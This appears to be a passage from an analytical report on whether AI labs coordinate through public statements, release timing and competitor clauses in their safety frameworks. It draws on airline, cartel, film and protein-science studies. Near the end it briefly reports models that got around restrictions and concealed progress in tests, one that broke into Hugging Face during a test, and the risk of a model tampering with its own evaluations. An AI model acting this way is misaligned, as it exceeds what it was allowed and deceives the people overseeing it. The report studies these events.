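This is strong evidence by the standards of observational data. The routes with a single carrier help rule out a national slump or a jump in fuel prices as the cause, because either would have affected those routes too. A shock confined to routes that several large airlines shared could still have produced both the talk and the cuts. The study supports coordination through public talk, but because the calls were only quarterly, it can't show whether one airline spoke first and the others followed its lead.

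### Announcements in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of outside shocks. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) reports an experiment in which 242 students played competing sellers for real money. Each group stayed together for at least 40 rounds. The competitive price was 54 or 55, and a monopolist would have charged 102.

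Some groups could not communicate. In others, each seller could announce a price before every round but did not have to charge it. A third set of groups could chat online for a minute before each round about almost anything except their identities and payments outside the laboratory. The table shows average prices in rounds 21 to 40, after the students had had time to learn.

| Sellers | No communication | Price announcements | Free chat |
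|---|---|---|---|
| Two with equal costs | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Two with unequal costs | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Three with equal costs | 56.3 | 57.7 | Not tested |
| Four with equal costs | Not tested | 59.2 | 93.4 |

Chat brought prices close to the monopoly level in every kind of market where the students could use it. Announcements helped pairs with equal costs raise prices, but unevenly. Of the 12 pairs, five settled on high, identical prices and five stayed near the competitive price. With so few pairs, a simple comparison of average prices can't rule out chance. Pairs with unequal costs also charged more when they could make announcements, but the two members of a pair rarely charged the same price, so Harrington and colleagues doubt that they were coordinating.

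With three sellers, announcements had almost no effect. Harrington and colleagues suggest that this is because a seller may believe a rival's announcement of a high price and still keep its own price low, since it can't tell whether the third seller believes the announcement too. With two sellers, the one making the announcement has only one rival to convince.

If this carries over to AI, three leading labs with different models, costs and customers would find it hard to coordinate by announcing only numbers or dates. However, the students' announcements in the experiment were more limited than real ones, because they could not say "I will match you if you go first", as AirTran in effect did. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that airlines are far less alike than the students' firms, yet seem to have coordinated through announcements.

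Andres used machine learning to sort the messages that players exchanged in another experiment, and found that communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel would behave. This effect disappeared when a player expressly refused to take part in the talk. If AI labs respond the same way, a general appeal for responsibility should do little, and a rival could stop even a specific proposal from working by publicly rejecting it.

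### Who the announcement is for

Firms have good reasons to speak in public even if no competitor is listening. Customers want notice of a price change, suppliers want to know how much to produce, and investors want to know what profits to expect. AI labs also speak to regulators and potential recruits. A safety framework can reassure a bank considering buying access to a model, persuade a legislator that the lab takes a risk seriously, or attract a researcher who wouldn't work for a careless company.

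This range of audiences also makes it harder for a firm that does want to collude to signal its rivals. If it announces a price increase and they assume it is talking to customers, they may take its business rather than match the increase.

Companies that announce prices to customers as well as rivals may still be colluding. In the 1990s the main vitamin producers ran a cartel, meeting in secret to agree on price increases and on which company would announce them first. The European Commission found that public announcements allowed the companies to pass off the increases as ordinary price leadership if anyone challenged them. *Cartel price announcements* (Marshall, Marx and Raiff, 2008) argues that the announcements were also meant for customers, who resisted a public increase less than a private one. The companies often announced increases long before they took effect, which left time to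 withdraw one if buyers objected.

Marshall and colleagues found that the pattern of announcements changed in 1985, years before the period covered by the companies' guilty pleas. Until then, producers other than the market leader, usually Roche, rarely led a price increase that others matched, but afterwards they often did. The chance of a new announcement also came to depend mainly on the time since the last one and little on costs or demand, as one would expect if the companies were following a schedule of meetings. Members of a secret cartel can therefore take turns leading, and a test that looks for one regular leader would miss such a cartel.

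Internal documents can show how rivals understood a public announcement. In 2009 an executive of the Dutch mobile operator KPN told a trade journal that the company would raise prices, but would make other plans if its market share came under heavy pressure. An internal email at T-Mobile, a rival that wanted to grow, described this as a "dilemma". A price increase alone would have been an opportunity for T-Mobile to win customers, so the word suggests that T-Mobile had also understood KPN's condition.

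Without such documents, one can ask whether a statement would be useful to anyone besides rivals if the rivals ignored it. Harrington thinks recommendations to rivals fail this test. Investors already know that a firm would like its competitors to charge more, so they learn nothing from hearing it unless the competitors are likely to comply.

That argument is persuasive for prices but weaker for safeguards. If a lab says that every developer should test its models for help with biological weapons, governments and the public learn that the lab considers the danger serious, even if no rival changes anything. The lab may still gain commercially, particularly if it already runs such tests and its rivals would have to start paying for them. It would be stronger evidence of coordination if a lab made its safeguards depend on what its rivals did when its own tests gave it no reason to change them.

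### Screening 367,000 earnings calls

Duso, Harrington and colleagues built a program to pick out which earnings calls deserve competition authorities' attention, since authorities can't read them all. *Public Communication and Collusion* (2025) applies it to 366,937 transcripts dated 2004 to 2022 from nearly 15,000 companies. A version of the study appeared online in the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics* in February 2026.

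The program counts pairs of words from two lists. One has 108 pairs about strategy, such as "price increase" and "reduce capacity", and the other has 503 about competition, such as "industry should" and "competitor will". More than half of the calls contained no pair from either list, and about a fifth contained pairs from both. The program is most useful when a company and its competitors all score high in the same quarter and keep doing so, and a person then has to read the calls.

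In a notable example from 2018, two makers of locks and door hardware, Assa Abloy and Allegion, publicly discussed their own and their competitors' price increases. On April 26 Assa Abloy told analysts on a call that the American market had not always followed its price increases, but that competitors had now announced their own. Later that day an analyst who had listened to the call asked Allegion about it, and an Allegion executive described Allegion as a price leader. On May 8 Allegion said that it would raise prices on July 1 and that its competitors should raise theirs too. By late July it reported that its main global competitors had followed.

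Those calls contain all three of Harrington's classes, or something close to them. But material costs were rising for both companies, so each would have had reason to raise prices anyway. Duso and colleagues do not accuse either company of collusion.

The program makes simple mistakes. It gives "we will reduce capacity" and "we will not reduce capacity" the same score, and "price increase" may refer to the price of steel the company buys. It also relies on a commercial database to identify competitors, which works badly for companies with many products. The database listed 438 competitors for Microsoft, including the mouse maker Logitech, and 444 for Google.

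Even so, the European Commission used an early version of the analysis before it inspected tyre manufacturers in 2024 on suspicion that they had coordinated prices partly through public statements. According to Duso and colleagues, one of whom works for the Commission and has been involved in the case, this was the first investigation the Commission had opened solely because of its own screening of public data. In July 2025 the EU's General Court held that the screening had provided enough evidence to justify inspections. Justifying an inspection takes much less evidence than proving collusion, and the investigation was still open when the working paper appeared that October.

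### What a screen of lab statements could show

People at AI labs have made statements that fit each of the three classes.

| Harrington's class | Statement |
|---|---|
| How the firm will respond to rivals | OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025: it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| What rivals should do | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, April 2025: OpenAI and Google DeepMind should put more resources into studying how models work inside |
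| What rivals will do | Ilya Sutskever, head of the lab Safe Superintelligence, November 2025: AI companies will become much more cautious about safety as AI grows more powerful |

The calls in autumn 2026 to slow AI development also count as recommendations. None of the statements in the table concerns prices, and each would interest regulators or the public even if no rival acted on it. They resemble the statements in Harrington's cases in form, but that resemblance is weak evidence of their purpose.

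A program like the one Duso and colleagues built could search the labs' frameworks, launch posts, essays and interviews for such language. Its word lists would need "release", "pause" and "safeguard" in place of "price" and "capacity", and "other developers" among the terms for competitors. It could then date each statement that mentioned rivals' conduct, measure how soon other labs used similar words, and check whether releases or safeguards changed afterwards. If a lab repeatedly spoke first and the others repeatedly echoed it and then acted, that would be worth investigating.

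Simultaneous announcements would not prove coordination, because a common shock, such as a serious incident or a new law, could prompt all the labs to speak at once. California rules that took effect in January 2026 required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, so some of the resemblance between those frameworks comes from the shared legal requirement.

The labs also provide far less data for comparison than the airlines did. Aryal and colleagues could observe many routes over 14 years, including routes with only one carrier. Only three labs have published statements, covering a little over three years since Anthropic released its first framework in September 2023. The nearest equivalent to a route with one carrier would be a capability that only one lab has. If labs were just as cautious with those capabilities as with ones their rivals also offered, coordination would be a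 less likely explanation for their caution. But such cases are rare, and they end quickly because leads last only about three months.

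## Whether labs lead and follow in release dates

After training a model, a lab must decide how long to test it when rivals may be about to launch their own. It may launch early to pre-empt them or wait in tacit coordination with them. Launch dates and what lab insiders have told reporters give some idea of which happens.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a lab earns 100 if it launches before its rival and 60 if it launches after. Its first week of safety testing saves it an average of 12 in refunds, lawsuits and lost trust, and each later week saves half as much as the one before. If the rival has a 5% chance of launching in any given week, each week of waiting costs the lab an average of 2, which is 5% of the 40 it loses by launching second. The lab therefore tests for three weeks, because a fourth would save only 1.5. If the rival's chance of launching rises to 20%, a week of waiting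 costs 8, and the lab stops testing after one week because a second would save only 6.

This can happen if the lab merely thinks the rival might launch early. The savings in the example include only the harm that the lab pays for, so if a bad launch also hurts outsiders, even three weeks may be too few.

If labs try to pre-empt each other, their launches should cluster, because a lab that expects a rival's launch brings its own forward, and a lab that launches second wants to follow quickly so that its rival doesn't have the attention to itself for long. Labs should then spend less time testing. Under tacit coordination, labs should either space out their launches so that each model gets a few weeks of attention, or all delay. If one lab postpones a model, the others should feel able to postpone theirs, and testing should take longer.

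Labs' release dates can also end up spaced apart without coordination. In a model of film releases by Belleflamme and Paolini, two competing producers either both open when demand is highest, or one opens at another time because the other has promoted its film more heavily. A lab might likewise avoid a rival's launch week just to get more press coverage.

### Film studios and protein scientists

Film studios have competed through release dates for decades, because cinema tickets cost about the same for every film. The average film takes almost 40% of its US box-office revenue in its first week. Einav (2002), in *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, studied 1,956 films that opened across the United States between 1985 and 1999. Studios named a specific date about five months ahead, then moved more than 60% of the films at least once, usually by a month or less (three-quarters of moves). Einav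 thinks most of the moves were strategic, partly because studios brought films forward about as often as they put them back, while production problems would mainly cause delays.

*Not All Rivals Look Alike* (Einav, 2010) found that, even after this manoeuvring, film releases cluster too tightly around big holidays, and that box-office revenue would rise if distributors moved some of them by one or two weeks. The 2002 paper estimated that if the studios had planned the whole calendar together, the industry's revenue would have been at most about 14.4% higher. Some of that gain would have come from correcting the studios' mistaken ideas about when people want to go to the cinema, so rivalry alone cost them less. Studios that were coordinating successfully would presumably have collected some of this money.

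Studios also use announcements to claim a release date. The biggest films entered the calendar about six months ahead, against just under five for all films. In *The Role of Commitment in the U.S. Movie Industry* (2015), a master's thesis covering films from 1983 to 2014, Morozov found that Universal and Paramount settled on their final dates much earlier than other studios and rarely moved in response to a competitor. Studios often kept an announced date even when a film would likely have earned more on another. Morozov concludes that these announcements probably carry some commitment, because a studio that changes its date has to rebook advertising and renegotiate with cinemas. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao similarly argued that some software firms appeared to announce products well before they were ready to discourage rivals from developing their own.

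AI labs seldom announce release dates months in advance, so a rival usually has no date to avoid. The labs are more like scientists who work in secret and fear that another team will publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied such races among biologists who determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A public database records when each team made progress and how well its structure fits the experimental data, an objective measure of quality.

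Hill and Stein first predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using facts that scientists knew before they started work. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with structures at the 10th. Teams working on the higher-ranked structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race. They finished more than two months faster, and the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

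Hill and Stein checked whether quality fell with importance because important proteins are harder to solve. They looked at government-funded groups whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and who cared less about publishing first. Quality fell less with importance in those groups, which suggests that racing caused much of the decline elsewhere. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a project if they believed it was very competitive.

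The reward for publishing first was moderate. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations. Later teams usually repaired the poor structures, but this nearly always required a new experiment, and each one cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

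If labs behave like these biologists, they will probably cut testing most for their flagship models, which attract the most competition and can do the most damage. A lab can fix a faulty model after launch more easily than a biologist can redo a structure, but it can't undo what people did with the model before the fix.

### Seventeen months of launches

The table lists the general-purpose models that Anthropic and OpenAI released from July 2025 to mid-November 2026, with the day of the month in brackets. Most dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and OpenAI's *Changelog*. The table leaves out image, voice and specialist models, and before July 2026 it includes only the first OpenAI release of each numbered version.

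| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 (5) | GPT-5 (7) |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 (29) | |
| October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 (15) | |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 (24) | GPT-5.1 (12) |
| December 2025 | | GPT-5.2 (11) |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5), Sonnet 4.6 (17) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5) |
| March 2026 | | GPT-5.4 (5) |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 (16) | GPT-5.5 (23) |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 (28) | |
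| June 2026 | Fable 5 (9), Sonnet 5 (30) | |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 (24) | GPT-5.6 (9) |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 (1), Opus 5.5 (22), Sonnet 5.5 (28) | GPT-6 Astra (3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 (7) | GPT-6.1 Terra (26) |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 (9) | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17) |

Labs that launch this often will sometimes launch close together by chance, which could explain why the two labs seem to be chasing each other, especially in September 2026. Suppose a lab has two rivals, and each rival launches eight times a year on random days. Any one rival launch has a 7/365 chance of falling in the seven-day window centered on the lab's own launch. The chance that all 16 rival launches fall outside the window is (1 − 7/365)^16, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one falls within three days of the lab's launch. With three such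 rivals, the chance is 37%.

The same reasoning applies to the dates in the table. Of the 506 days from July 1, 2025 to November 18, 2026, 111 were within three days of an Anthropic launch. An OpenAI launch on a random day would therefore have had a 22% chance of falling that close to one, and OpenAI's 12 launches would have produced 2.6 such pairs on average. There were five: one in August 2025, one on February 5, 2026, and three in September 2026. Random dates would produce five or more pairs about one time in ten.

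That is weak evidence of bunching, and it depends on where the count begins. If the count starts with Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, there are four pairs, compared with an expected 2.7, a result that would happen by chance about one time in four.

The two same-day launches are similarly inconclusive. Neither lab launched a model on a weekend, and about two-thirds of the launches fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Given this pattern, two or more same-day launches would happen by chance about one time in eight. OpenAI also published a pair of open-weight models on August 5, 2025, the day Anthropic launched Opus 4.1. Counting them would make coincidence much less likely, but then OpenAI's other secondary releases should count too, and several of those had no Anthropic launch nearby.

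The dates give even less support to tacit coordination, which should have produced fewer close pairs of launches than chance. The labs also didn't take unusually long breaks together. The longest stretch without a launch from any of them was 56 days, from December 11, 2025 to February 5, 2026, which included the winter holidays. If the 28 launches had been scattered at random over the full period studied, the longest gap would typically have been about 70 days.

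A lab that regularly led should usually release first. Anthropic released first in all four close pairs whose order is clear, by two days in August 2025, by minutes in February 2026, and by two days and then one day in September. If coin tosses decided the order, one lab or the other would still come first in all four pairs one time in eight. In a day or two, a follower could at most move the launch of a model it had already finished.

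A lab may even release first in response to a rival's upcoming release, because labs often know roughly what their rivals have ready. 新智元's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (November 2, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had already appeared on a user's bill and that references to Anthropic's next models had turned up in its source code. Such clues can mislead. The report gave the Claude models' version number as 5.5, but Anthropic released them a week later as 5.2.

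Including Google and xAI adds more closely timed releases, but with more labs, more releases would also fall close together by chance. In November 2025 all four labs released models within 13 days: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 17th, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, 2026, two days after Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The November cluster could reflect a race, but each lab might also have wanted a new model on sale before the holidays.

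### Conferences, chips and shared discoveries

Conferences explain some of the release dates. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference. Anthropic had released Sonnet 5.5 the day before, but OpenAI can't have timed its release as a reply, because it had set the conference date in advance. Anthropic could have picked the day before DevDay on purpose. Amazon also introduced its open-weight model Ergo at its annual cloud conference, as Stratechery's *Keynotes (Product Announcements)* notes.

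A lab can also time a release to pre-empt a rival's conference. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to get in ahead of Google.

New chips and shared discoveries could explain why several labs have better models in the same season, but not why two of them launch on the same afternoon. A new generation of chips reaches customers over many months, and the labs don't all use the same ones. Google trains on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's as well as Nvidia's. Research ideas spread faster, but still not within days. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering, on September 12, 2024. Google released an experimental reasoning model 14 weeks later, and Anthropic released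 its first about 24 weeks after o1-preview.

Governments can also affect release dates. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and suspended access to it on June 12. This week in Claude's *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026) attributes the suspension to a US export-control directive. OpenAI released no new general-purpose model during the almost three weeks when its main competitor's best model was unavailable. Anthropic restored access on July 1, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 eight days later. OpenAI may have felt less pressure during the suspension, or GPT-5.6 may just not have been ready.

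### Launches with a reported motive

In a few cases, people inside the labs have explained the timing of a launch, most clearly in Google's response to ChatGPT. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but had not released it to the general public. That December, Google executives told staff that a bad answer would hurt the company's reputation more than it would a start-up's. In terms of the earlier example, Google had more to gain from testing, so it waited longer.

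Google responded to ChatGPT's success within weeks. The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and created a faster review track for AI products. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. It opened Bard to the public on March 21, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. An early advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

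In late 2025 the roles reversed. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. On December 1 Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo telling OpenAI's staff that the company would concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising and a shopping agent. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December and then moved the date up. OpenAI released the model on December 11, which was 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

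Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said at the launch that OpenAI had worked on the model for many months, and that the code red had helped but wasn't the reason it was released that week. Her account doesn't conflict with The Verge's, because a lab can spend months on a model and still move its launch by two weeks. The code red fits pre-emption well, but it also delayed several products, so pressure from a rival sped up only the work OpenAI thought would win users back.

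On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released coding models within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic moved its announcement 15 minutes earlier. This was a clear case of pre-emption, but it had almost no effect on safety, since 15 more minutes of testing wouldn't have found anything. How the two labs came to choose the same hour of the same day matters more, and neither has explained it.

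The same-day launches of September 22, 2026 came while lab leaders were publicly discussing a slowdown. Campbell (2026) also noted this contrast in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*. No report has shown that either lab moved its date because of the other.

The evidence on motive is no better for November 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on the 9th and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by the 17th. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists the OpenAI model as available to developers from the 18th. If the bill that 新智元 described was genuine, OpenAI was already running its model for some users a week before Anthropic's launch. In that case, OpenAI can't have built the model in response to the launch, but it could still have chosen the release date for that reason.

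### What happened to testing

Pre-emption matters for safety mainly if it shortens testing. The best-documented examples come from employees and outside testers who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously.

The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard in March 2023 because they thought it produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such debates. A limited launch is a compromise between waiting and letting a rival release first, and labs have used it since. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, paying ChatGPT users got it first. OpenAI said that offering it to outside developers would require "different safeguards", according to Quartz (2026). A lab can therefore claim an early release date for a model that some of its customers can't use yet.

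OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's conference. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of the model into a single week. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

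In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI had spent about six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and a GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

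OpenAI's reply is partly plausible. An automated test can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a week in 2023. But automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to write a test for, the kind that took GPT-4's testers two months to find. METR, an evaluation group that tested o3 before its release, also said that it had relatively little time and used only simple tools, and that the model might be capable of more than it had measured.

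Anthropic wrote in its system card for Opus 4.6, one of the two models launched on February 5, 2026, that staff "under time pressure" relied heavily on the model to debug the software used to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with the tests meant to catch it. The card doesn't specify whether the pressure came from OpenAI's launch or from Anthropic's own schedule.

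These accounts show that some launches were rushed and that people involved blamed competitors. They don't show how much worse the testing was, because AI has no equivalent of the protein database's quality scores. They also come disproportionately from OpenAI, whose staff have talked to the press more than most labs' staff, so they can't show which lab rushes the most. A fair comparison would need each lab to publish when it finished training each model, gave testers access and decided to launch.

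Shortly before DevDay, OpenAI also shelved a flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *你放假，AI在进化* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model reasoned much better than its predecessor but fell short of the company's standards for staying within what users had authorised and telling them clearly what it had done. In some tests it had got around restrictions and concealed its progress.

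OpenAI had commercial reasons to delay its flagship, although simple pre-emption would have predicted a launch because Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only a week earlier. Some investment-bank analysts called the delay sensible, because an agent that exceeded its authority inside a customer's systems could bring lawsuits, penalties and a lasting loss of trust. OpenAI also still had a model to present at DevDay. GPT-6.1 Sol did almost as well as the flagship on agent tasks such as coding, at a fifth of the price.

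If the two labs were coordinating, the delay also gave Anthropic a chance to slow down at less risk, but Anthropic kept launching models. It released Sonnet 5.5 the day before DevDay, Haiku 5.5 eight days after DevDay, and Fable 5.2 on November 9, about a week before OpenAI had a new flagship to compete with it.

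## When one lab relaxes a safeguard

A lab that weakens a safeguard competes much as a firm does when it cuts its price, and its rivals have to decide whether to do the same. Several labs have described in advance how they might respond. A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a lab change its safeguards because of what rivals do.

### What the labs have written about rivals

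Since April 15, 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has included a clause for cases where another developer releases a model with High or Critical dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. In such a case, OpenAI wrote when it announced the change, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI won't deploy models with High capabilities without strong safeguards, and it requires safeguards for Critical capabilities even during development.

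Before lowering its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is. The rationale is that a rival's careless release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards then prevent less harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause within a day.

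The clause still appears to be in force in December 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework. It still used the existing thresholds on September 1, when it rated its Astra model Critical for hacking in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for its new training rules.

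Anthropic had a similar clause six months before OpenAI. From October 2024, a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy let it lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI knew that version of the policy, because it noted in its own framework that its new safeguards reports paralleled Anthropic's. It may have followed Anthropic on the competitor clause too, although two labs with the same concern could have written similar clauses independently.

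Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had committed it to pause development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

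The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet. It gave up its commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, much as OpenAI considered cutting prices in June 2026 before Anthropic had cut its own.

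The new policy contains three promises about competitors, all about raising safeguards. They mostly apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in building such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
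| All competitors at that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay if necessary |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The word "all" makes the middle promise fragile, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from matching the careful ones. Anthropic also wants strong evidence of what rivals are doing, and concedes that it will often lack this information. It clarified in April that it might pause in other situations too, but did not commit to doing so. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it for admitting this openly rather than breaking them silently.

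Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised on April 17, lets the company consider the safeguards on other public models when it decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. Its reasoning is that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. Google DeepMind may also accept a lower level of security than it normally recommends if that level matches what others apply to comparable models. OpenAI would have to announce such a decision, but these provisions don't require Google DeepMind to do so. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised the revision's stricter security standard but found that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

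Meta, by contrast, has lowered the threshold for applying its strictest rules. Its first framework, from February 2025, reserved the highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model no more dangerous than those already available could hardly qualify, so rivals' weak safeguards made Meta's own models look safer. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement on April 8, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, under which a model needs only to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Meta still compares each new model with similar ones from other developers.

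xAI, now part of SpaceX, relied on fixed numbers in its framework of August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. That limit doesn't change when a rival becomes less careful, although xAI can rewrite it.

### The clause as a promise to match

Shops often promise to match any competitor's lower price. Salop (1986) explained in *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Co-ordination* how such promises can keep prices high. If a shop expects its rival to match a price cut immediately, it leaves its price alone, because a cut would win no customers and reduce what it earns on each sale.

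A competitor clause might deter labs from weakening safeguards in the same way. Suppose a lab that weakens a safeguard wins business worth 4 if its rivals keep theirs, and nothing if they weaken theirs too. Either way, it saves c by not running the safeguard and expects to lose 1 through lawsuits and damaged trust. If nobody matches it, the lab gains 4 + c − 1, so it comes out ahead. If everyone matches it immediately, it gains only c − 1, which is a loss when c is less than 1.

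If rivals are certain to match, the lab keeps its safeguard when c is below 1. When c is above 1, the lab gains from relaxing the safeguard even if every rival copies it. Each rival gains too, so the weaker safeguard spreads whether or not anyone promised to match.

How quickly rivals match the change matters a great deal. Suppose the 4 arrives evenly over 13 weeks, about as long as a leading model now stays ahead.

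| Rivals' response | Gain if c = 0.5 | Gain if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match immediately | −0.5 | 1 |
| Match halfway through the 13 weeks | 1.5 | 3 |
| Never match | 3.5 | 5 |

When c is 0.5, a lab that relaxes a safeguard breaks even if it keeps an eighth of the available business. Rivals would have to match within about 11 days to deter it. If they would match either immediately or never, the chance of a match would have to be above 87.5%. A partial match may also fail to deter the lab, which still gains if the remaining difference in safeguards leaves it with more than an eighth of the business. OpenAI promises only a partial match, because it has to stay more protective than the lab it is responding to.

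OpenAI's other conditions also slow it down, since it could hardly confirm a rival's safeguards, estimate the effect on worldwide risk and publish its conclusions in 11 days. Similarly, Hviid and Shaffer (1999) showed in *Hassle Costs* that shops' price-matching guarantees may not raise prices at all if claiming the match is even slightly inconvenient for customers.

Shops also benefit because their customers enforce the promise. A customer who wants the discount brings in the rival's advertisement and insists on the lower price. A lab's customers will complain when its model refuses requests that a competitor's model accepts, so the lab will probably hear about the competitor's weaker filter quickly. But customers have no similar reason to find out whether the competitor protects its models against theft. Nor can anyone insist that OpenAI lower its safeguards, since it said only that it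 "may" do so.

Even without a clause, rivals have reason to match. A lab that keeps its safeguard loses 4, while one that relaxes it too recovers the 4, saves c and risks 1. Any lab considering a cut should already expect rivals to match, so the clause adds little to the threat.

The value of c depends on the safeguard. Publishing a safety document or keeping a filter on one topic costs little, so c is probably below 1 and a fast match could protect the safeguard. Other safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system for monitoring what its models do would add about 20% to the computing used to run models on the work it monitors. A lab could save a lot by dropping such a system even if every rival did the same. The labs seem to face both cases, but the clause does little to deter them in either, because matching is too slow to protect the cheap safeguards and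 wouldn't protect the expensive ones even if it were immediate.

More likely, a lab is restrained by the harm it expects to suffer itself. OpenAI adopted the 20% system after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) that monitoring had not been running on that model because the company had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It made none of these measures depend on what rivals did. In terms of the example, OpenAI had learned from the breach that its own expected loss was well above 1.

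The example leaves out harm to people outside the labs. If c is 2 and each lab's cut does 10 units of harm to outsiders, the labs still gain 1 each and the cut spreads. Outsiders would be better off if the clauses worked as Salop described.

The developers most likely to trigger OpenAI's clause are also hard to deter. Some publish open-weight models and earn little from each user, so they have little business to lose when OpenAI matches them. They also can't take a model back after publishing it. Because such models are only about half a year behind the leading ones in hacking, OpenAI may be able to point to one with weaker protection within months of adding a safeguard for a new hacking ability. The clause could then apply regularly even if no leading lab had relaxed a safeguard.

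For OpenAI, the clause works more as permission than as a threat. OpenAI is not known to have used it, perhaps because it has less conspicuous options. Under a separate part of the framework, the staff group that reviews safeguards already considers what other developers have released when it decides whether OpenAI's protections are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to acknowledge this publicly.

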